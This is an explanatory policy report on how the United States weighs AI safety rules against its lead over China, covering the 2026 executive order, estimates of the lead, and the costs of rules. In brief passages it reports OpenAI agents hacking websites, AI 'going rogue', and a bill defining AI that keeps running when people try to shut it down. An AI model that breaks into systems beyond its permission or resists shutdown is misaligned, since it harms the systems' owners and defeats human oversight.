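# Setting national rules for AI development when a rival power is competing

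## What a government has to decide, and the terms it needs

National rules for AI development are the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements a state uses to govern how companies build and test AI systems. These rules burden the state's own companies, and a rival state may gain from the resulting delay. The United States and China are the main case because they are the two leading AI powers and each considers the other when making its rules. The European Union, which has one comprehensive AI law, is a useful comparison.

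On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order (an instruction to federal agencies) a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have invited AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. It was a response to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had held back from the public in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). He signed an order after all on 2 June.

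The two texts were nearly the same. The lobbying firm BGR compared them in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The government's period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult. So the argument about China cut 60 days from a review that was voluntary in both versions.

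It is also uncertain how far that argument explains the cancellation. Some of Nextgov's sources said in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) that several chief executives could not make the ceremony. One source told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation as such. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites press accounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, phoned the president that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The Washington Post also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, both said the conversations came only after Trump had decided. Trump still thought the argument good enough to give in public.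 In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects opponents to use it against any stricter law.

The argument has a real problem behind it. A testing rule delays companies and their customers at home, while its benefits also reach other countries. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee on AI, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models was a "reasonable idea" but could slow development a great deal. If a test keeps an American model from helping someone break into hospital software, hospitals in China and Europe are safer too, though no Chinese or European company has had to wait. Harm also crosses borders. Agents built by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, hacked into several websites in 2026,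 including an Australian government portal, according to a report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

A government may also care about its position relative to other countries. One that cared only about safety and prosperity would adopt a rule if the harm it prevented at home exceeded the losses it caused there. A government with a strategic rival (a state whose gain in AI it treats as a loss to its own security or standing) also counts the part of its lead that the rule gives up, weighted by how much it values the lead. The lead is the time the country behind would need to reach what the country ahead can do now. A rule can therefore be good for both countries taken together and still look like a loss to whichever government goes first. This extra loss is close to zero if the rule doesn't change the pace of development, and it becomes a gain if the rule keeps a rival from stealing the technology.

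### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often rely on compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model, which they can count in operations or chips. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, applies only to developers that train models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead picks out models by their skill at cyber operations, which agencies measure with classified tests. With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training starts whether the rule will apply, but compute is only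 a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Tests measure the capabilities that matter, but no one can run them until a developer has built all or a good part of the model.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A rival that steals them can close a gap unusually cheaply, without paying for the training run. A rule that requires developers to guard their weights costs them money but may well protect their country's lead.

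Development rules govern how companies train, test and secure models, including testing before release, and how they use models internally before customers do. Rules on use govern what customers then do with the models, and include bans on deceptive deepfakes and limits on software that screens job applicants. The distinction matters for competition between countries because a development rule can change how fast a country's best models improve, whereas a rule on use mostly changes what happens inside that country. The Trump administration's March 2026 proposals to Congress draw a similar line. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *White House releases national AI policy framework*, the proposals say that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models. The stated reason, quoted by DHInsights, is that development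 has "key foreign policy and national security implications". The proposals would leave child protection and consumer fraud to the states.

Last, a country adopts a unilateral rule whatever its rival does, while the strictness of a reciprocal rule depends on the rival's conduct. The June order is unilateral because no clause in it depends on what China does. A reciprocal version might have set the review at 30 days and lengthened it once China imposed something comparable. Reciprocal rules need verification, a way for one state to check that another is keeping a promise, which is hard to arrange without talks between the two governments.

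### Who can make the rules

In the United States, the president can act fastest, but his actions are easy to undo. Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Rules meant to last have to come from Congress. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026), a report on the June signing, says that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is slightly too strong, since Biden's order required companies to share the results of safety tests, as Pigman points out.

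Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier-model safety but expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

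The states have filled some of the gap, and Washington has fought over preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's moves since then has been a statute. Lawmakers also disagree about how much state law a federal law should displace. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties for developers on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Lori Trahan,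 one of the two lawmakers who wrote it, now wants federal law to displace only the weaker state laws.

The Communist Party leadership sets China's direction on AI. In late January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials at a study session that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and that China must not let it "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Below the leadership, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads in writing and enforcing the rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and its technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees ethical guidelines, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. These bodies often act together. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning commission jointly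 issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Trivium China, a research firm, described the aim as faster development and stronger security at once.

Chinese leaders consider competition with the United States when they weigh control of AI against growth, much as Trump considers competition with China when he weighs safety. Unlike Trump, they have mostly made this decision while their country was behind. When a trade war with Washington began in 2018, they saw state-directed AI development as a way to close the technological gap, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and for the first few years they regulated very little.

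### Three positions

People who want to regulate lightly can argue that if American companies wait and Chinese companies do not, dangerous capabilities will arrive anyway, from developers over whom Washington has no authority. Those capabilities also help with defence, because a model that finds flaws in software lets the software's owners repair them, and the owners would like to have it before an attacker does. That is why the White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises speed and says the administration's one goal is to see the best and safest technology "deployed rapidly". Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* calls the American lead tenuous and adds that supply shortages and slow energy projects already hold the industry back. Rules also tend to grow, and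 Sacks worried that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory. He suspected people who fear AI of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy.

Sacks also claimed that approval before release would solve a problem that "didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That claim held up only for a matter of weeks before Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available to all its customers, as Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026). A company that withholds a model voluntarily can release it whenever it thinks it should. The rest of the case for light regulation is much stronger, but it depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a given rule would use up. Examining a model for 30 days, under a scheme that developers may decline, cannot use up much.

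Those who hold that safety and leadership are compatible say that the second quantity is usually small. As evidence, Sheehan writes that China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States in that time. He attributes this to capital, research talent and compute, which he thinks matter far more than policy, and not to the regulations. If he is right, a government can ask for a good deal of testing before its lead suffers. He also sees a commercial benefit, since tests let outsiders verify what companies claim, and a public that trusts the claims will adopt the products more readily. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had already presented responsible innovation as a way for the United States to lead. OpenAI's head of global affairs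 welcomed Trump's order in similar terms, but this is weak evidence because the company may opt out of the scheme.

The Chinese example supports tests before release quite well, but it provides little evidence about a rule that would slow or stop training. By Sheehan's own account, the most important of the Chinese regulations was written mainly to stop models from producing content that the censors forbid. It made companies wait for permission to serve the public, in some cases for months, and led others to leave generative AI altogether. It did not limit how large a model anyone could train.

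The third position is that the race itself is the main danger. If the worst outcome is that some company builds a system nobody can control, winning the race is no protection, because the leading country gets there first. Competition also leaves both countries less time to check their work. A scholar of international relations and technology argues along these lines in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, saying that after the recent cases of AI "going rogue", an unregulated American industry threatens the United States more than a Chinese surge would. The scholar grants that a Chinese lead would be an alarming setback, but holds that slowing down in America would slow China too.

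The argument depends mostly on that last claim, which needs a mechanism. Two are plausible. Chinese developers may be learning from American models and methods, so fewer American advances would leave them less to learn from, or Beijing may feel less need to hurry when Washington is not hurrying. Neither would stop Chinese development, and the first would matter less as Chinese developers catch up.

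The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would write this position into law. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, though the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general. The bill sets its own criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of any such system and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The obvious objection to a unilateral pause is that the country gives up its lead and still faces the danger if its rival carries on. A reciprocal pause avoids this objection if the rival can be held to it. Speaking in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump acknowledged that AI had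 "some bad elements" that needed careful management but ruled out "globalist regulation" in any form, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

Anyone choosing between these positions on evidence has to ask first how long the lead is, then how much of a burden a rule imposes at home, and then how the rival is likely to respond. The record of China and the European Union helps with the second question. It makes sense only after that to decide what obligations to place on developers, what to do about export limits and state control, whether to act before or after a capability appears, and which rules should depend on what the rival does.

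## Measuring the lead over a rival

In 2026, serious evaluators published estimates of both four months and eight months for the gap between the best models and those behind them. They were measuring different things. A 30-day review that delayed development for the full 30 days would use up a quarter of a four-month lead but only an eighth of an eight-month one. The lead in models is only one of several leads that a government might care about.

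### Leads of different kinds

In testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared the United States and China on several measures. He put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. The American advantage in compute was much larger. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts American compute at ten times China's.

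The United States also leads in chips. American companies design the best AI chips, but they depend on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, so they use older machines that yield fewer good chips at a higher cost. Even so, Chan reports that Chinese chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which the American company Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

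Adoption is harder to rank. American companies earn far more from their models, but Chinese models, which are mostly free to download, have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Download counts are weak evidence of how much work a model does afterwards. In robotics, the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks American robot makers may struggle to produce on that scale, though he notes that Tesla and Google's Waymo lead the world in self-driving cars. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to dominate in applications, especially in manufacturing.

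Military use is the hardest to observe. Chan says only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. Anyone who claims to know which country leads in military AI is probably inferring it from compute or the quality of civilian models.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose something close to a single number that combines these measures. They compare AI models to fighter aircraft, where a few planes of the latest generation can beat many older ones, and they would count a country's working compute together with its frontier models in each generation. They call the measure notional and have not tested it. It would favour the United States because it counts the two things in which America leads and leaves out factories and robots. A single score would also hide which of these leads a given rule puts at risk.

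### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Evaluators usually score many models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They then work out how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, while the best American models are closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough substitute for the gap between the countries.

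Epoch AI, a research institute, measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a separate figure for hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, most of them run by others.

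| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
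| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treated each model as a pupil and each task as a question, and it assumed that the chance of model i solving task j depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

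p(i, j) = σ(θ(i) − δ(j))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI gives a margin of error for the scores but not for the eight-month gap.

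DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek at 90 percent and GPT-5.5 at 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored them at 44 and 78. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance.

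*How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across many developers, with a gap nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. The analysis also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which data points to keep, though the human authors checked its judgments and sometimes overruled them.

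Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models comes from a lenient test. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model met this standard if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The gap can also be estimated from the rate of progress. Open models were on average 8 index points behind, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, with an interval of six to a little over nine months.

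The measured lead also depends on the day it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a gap of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a widely used commercial index. That figure dates from the model's release. A follower's lag is shortest at release and grows until the follower releases something better. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging over every day. For general ability, six to ten months is therefore a more reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence than four.

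The gap in hacking skills looks slightly smaller. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. It did worse on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, getting only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model that stops partway may also lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI separately notes that the simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike a well-protected real one. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

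The reception of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, shows how quickly people can judge a whole country's progress from a single result. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its high rank in a test of building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a wider gap in hacking. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never became able to run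 arbitrary code, which the best American models managed 20 times on average. These tests were few and covered only hacking, so they refute the idea that the lead had vanished in general but not the claim about web pages.

A model that lags behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

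Nearly all these comparisons cover only released models. Companies sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the gap between the best models the two countries' laboratories have built may be larger than the published one, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, is often cited as evidence of a much narrower gap. Its 2025 edition put the top American model 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. The scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Percentage gaps mean little on this scale because its zero is arbitrary. At scores near 1,400, a 1.7 percent lead is about 23 points, which corresponds to users preferring the American model roughly 53 times in 100. That result is useful for comparing the models in everyday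 chat, but it doesn't give the lag in months and is little guide to how they do on hard tasks.

### From compute to time

Governments know more about chips than about unreleased models, so it is tempting to calculate the lead from compute. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the rival, and that the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year. Going back t years divides the leader's compute by g^t, so the leader was at the rival's present level when g^t equalled R. Taking logarithms gives:

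t = ln(R) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a country with a tenfold compute advantage leads its rival by ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. A twofold advantage gives a lead of about 5 months. Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the advantage, a country whose advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold still keeps 12 of its 17 months. Chip sales and smuggling can reduce the advantage by more than half.

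The result is sensitive to g. Astral Codex Ten converts the same tenfold advantage into a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of between tenfold and just over threefold a year. The formula also assumes that growth has been steady, that each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model, and that a given amount of compute produces an equally good model regardless of who uses it or when. The second assumption is doubtful because American compute is divided among several competing companies, which also need it to serve their customers, while a Chinese company could concentrate its compute on one training run.

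The third assumption is plainly false, and it probably explains much of why the measured lag is so much shorter than 17 months. A Chinese developer today can read recent papers and use whatever its competitors have discovered in those 17 months. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, and that both countries have them. Effective compute at the frontier then grows by a factor of 15 a year, and a tenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, which is close to the measured lags.

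Copying shortens the lag further. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributes several to Chinese companies. Chan takes these campaigns seriously but doubts that they explain everything, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Many of these innovations save compute, for example by activating only part of the network for each piece of text or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Chinese developers also have more compute than official sales suggest, because they use smuggled chips and computers abroad.

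Training compute has become a loose guide to a model's ability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute, but the two models scored 150 and 148 on Epoch's index, within each other's margins of error. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison doesn't prove that Chinese engineers are more efficient, because Moonshot had five more months of other people's discoveries to draw on.

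These figures measure the lead by the age of the American models China has now matched, but a government needs to know how long China will take to match today's American models. That depends on China's own rate of growth. If Chinese compute grew threefold a year, it would take about 25 months, not 17, to reach the current American level. Copying could make the wait far shorter, but copying could also become harder, since nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. A past lead of eight months is therefore only a rough forecast of the next one.

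### Estimates that serve a purpose

The United States has overestimated a rival's strength before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have 500 such missiles within a few years. Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over this "missile gap" and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts had to base their estimates on what Soviet factories could build. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured high estimates. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona satellites, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United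 States already had.

Evaluators can download and test most of the best Chinese AI models, which analysts in 1958 could not do with Soviet missiles. But they have much less evidence about unreleased models, total compute and military use, and there the temptation to assume that a rival has built everything it could is still strong.

Some of those who describe the race also stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation based largely on a paper by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, collects cases going back to 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the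 Senate that restricting facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. When California considered a bill to require safety tests in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

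The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has cited China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Appealing to the race can't settle the choice between these policies, because it is used to support both. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive and lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the contest it describes. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls.

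The rivalry can be real even if companies exaggerate it, just as the Soviet missile programme existed even though the Air Force exaggerated it. Transformer's cases show that companies have used the argument when it suited them, which is a reason to distrust their numbers but not evidence about how good Chinese models are. That evidence comes from CAISI and AISI, neither of which sells models, and they found Chinese developers less than a year behind in important fields. Ó hÉigeartaigh's strongest objection also concerns the Chinese government's aims, which benchmarks can't measure.

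### What an official estimate should contain

CAISI, an American government office, could produce a proper estimate. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition. CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but a minister or member of Congress would need more than a score for each new release to judge how much a 30-day rule would reduce the American lead.

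An estimate should specify what it measures, since "ahead in AI" could refer to hacking, compute or robots. It should give a range and explain what produces it, such as whether the tests were public and how strictly the evaluators defined catching up. A fair estimate for mid-2026 might be that the best released Chinese models match American models from six to ten months earlier on general tasks and from four to seven months earlier in hacking, with no reliable figure for unreleased models or military use. The estimate needs a date because one strong release can suddenly shorten the gap. It should also identify who produced it and what they stood to gain. This applies even to CAISI, whose job is to advance American leadership in AI as well as measure it. Britain's AISI has already run one test jointly with CAISI, and a second body that publishes its own figures would make it harder for a company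 or a president to pick whichever number is most convenient.

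## Estimating what a rule costs at home

Companies usually state the cost of a rule in money, but a government worried about a rival wants to know how much of its lead the rule will use up. When the money is converted into time, rules that only cost money use up little of the lead, while rules that make a developer wait can use up much more.

### How a rule can cost ground

A company that has to publish a safety policy, report incidents or protect whistleblowers must pay lawyers and evaluators, and some of its engineers write reports instead of improving models, but training continues. Testing before release delays the release if the company may not sell the model until the examiners finish. A rule that requires a developer to contain or secure a model before training it further can delay training, and a pause is intended to delay it.

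Rules on use are more likely to make companies abandon products. A firm that sells software to hospitals or employers may decide that the revenue doesn't justify taking on a vague duty or risking a large fine, and drop the product or keep it out of one state. Firms and researchers may also leave the country. They have the most reason to leave when their government forbids or stops funding work that another government welcomes. A frontier developer can't easily move its data centres, but its researchers can take jobs abroad.

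Delaying training does the most damage to a lead because it pushes back every later model. If only the release is delayed, the developer waits longer for customers and revenue, but it can train its next model in the meantime. It can also use the finished model in its own research, unless the rule covers internal use too.

### The cost in days

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the main American safety bills of 2025. These bills mostly ask the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that already run such tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, to cost at least $25 billion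 to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He thought the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

These are guesses, and Alexander sympathises with the people who want the rules. It is still possible to work out what they imply. If a rule adds a fraction c to the cost of a training run, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a run only 1/(1 + c) times as large. With compute growing by a factor of g each year, the formula that converts compute into time gives:

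days of lead lost = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 1 percent cost takes about 2 days off the lead, a 2 percent cost about 4.5 days and a 10 percent cost about 22. With threefold growth, the 10 percent cost takes off 32 days. Alexander also considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten and that ten such rules follow one another. At fivefold growth, ten rules that each added 10 percent would together take off about seven months, which is roughly the whole lead. So one cheap rule doesn't threaten the lead, but many moderately expensive ones could.

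Alexander's 1 percent includes delay, which is hard to treat as a share of a budget. A company can often cover an unexpected bill by spending more, but it can't recover a lost month that way. By the formula, losing 30 days of development shortens a lead as much as a 14 percent rise in the price of training, and losing 90 days shortens it as much as a 49 percent rise. A government should therefore count delay directly.

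The table shows this estimate for a hold on release. It is based on the shortest serious estimate of the lead, four months (about 122 days), and on the assumption that a company needs 30 days to prepare a finished model for release whatever the law requires.

| How the review fits into the company's work | 30-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| It runs alongside the 30 days of preparation | No loss | 60 days, half the lead |
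| It starts after the preparation, while training of the next model goes on | 30 days, a quarter of the lead | 90 days, three quarters of the lead |
| Training of the next model waits for it too | 30 days per model, the whole lead after about four models | 90 days per model, the whole lead by the second model |

If training continues during the 30-day delay, the time is lost only once. Every model comes out 30 days later than it would have, but the interval between models stays the same and the lead in unreleased models doesn't change. If training pauses too, the lost time adds up with each model, provided the rival loses none.

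The 90-day review in the May draft of Trump's order could have used up half of a four-month lead, but only if the order had required companies to wait. Examiners can shorten a review by starting on unfinished versions of a model, though the finished model may have abilities that the earlier versions lacked.

### Much larger estimates

The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives a far larger figure. It estimates that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The association is a trade group, and CFO Dive lists Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google among the companies it lobbies for.

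Of that sum, $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, starts from CCIA's own finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. He assumes preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent, which gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, and applies that gain to $1.3 trillion of spending over ten years on consultants, accountants and similar contractors.

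The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and he attributes the entire gain to preemption. In effect, he assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade if state laws stayed in force. If he had applied the 20 percent from the first half of his calculation, the tax gain would have been about $112 billion. Another version of his estimate puts the total at no more than $269 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions and has no independent estimate behind it. Even a sound figure would be weak evidence about the lead over China in frontier models, because it depends on how quickly office workers adopt AI.

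The complaint about differing state laws is stronger than the bill count cited to support it. By CCIA's count, state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gave the example of some online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also fears that each state will define AI products differently. He thinks small businesses would suffer most and some services would withdraw from the most difficult states.

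Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes a slightly different argument, that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state law. If he is right, they need one compliance programme, not fifty, and their burden depends on how strict that law is. Costs multiply where laws contradict each other, as in Schruers' example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah who spoke on the same panel, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks and let the states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Frontier developers would then avoid most of the overlap in rules on development but would still face overlapping rules on use.

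Alexander also thinks that rules on use can be expensive. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI. Such a law imposes a small, continual cost on very many organisations, some of which may never adopt AI as a result. He can't express this cost as a share of training costs, and he thinks it matters more to the contest with China, which he expects to compete mainly in applications.

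The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* replies that modest rules are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and criticizes opponents for not estimating the costs. CCIA did estimate them, though mostly for companies that use AI. The reply is convincing about compliance costs for the largest developers, but less so about small firms or about delay, which a large company can't always avoid by spending more.

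A calculation in days of training leaves out the loss of foreign customers, which is the subject of the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that American limits on chip exports offended allies by sorting them into tiers. It says governments are now turning to local suppliers or to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. The article gives no figure for the loss and doesn't discuss domestic safety rules. Its argument would apply to a testing rule only if the rule delayed American models or raised their prices enough for foreign buyers to choose something else. A 30-day delay seems unlikely to do that, but the worry is reasonable for rules that keep a model off the market for a long time.

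### What earlier restrictions did to innovation

Economists have measured how several older rules affected research and business. Public bodies funded at least part of each study described here, so the studies deserve more trust than a lobby's estimate, but none of them concerns AI.

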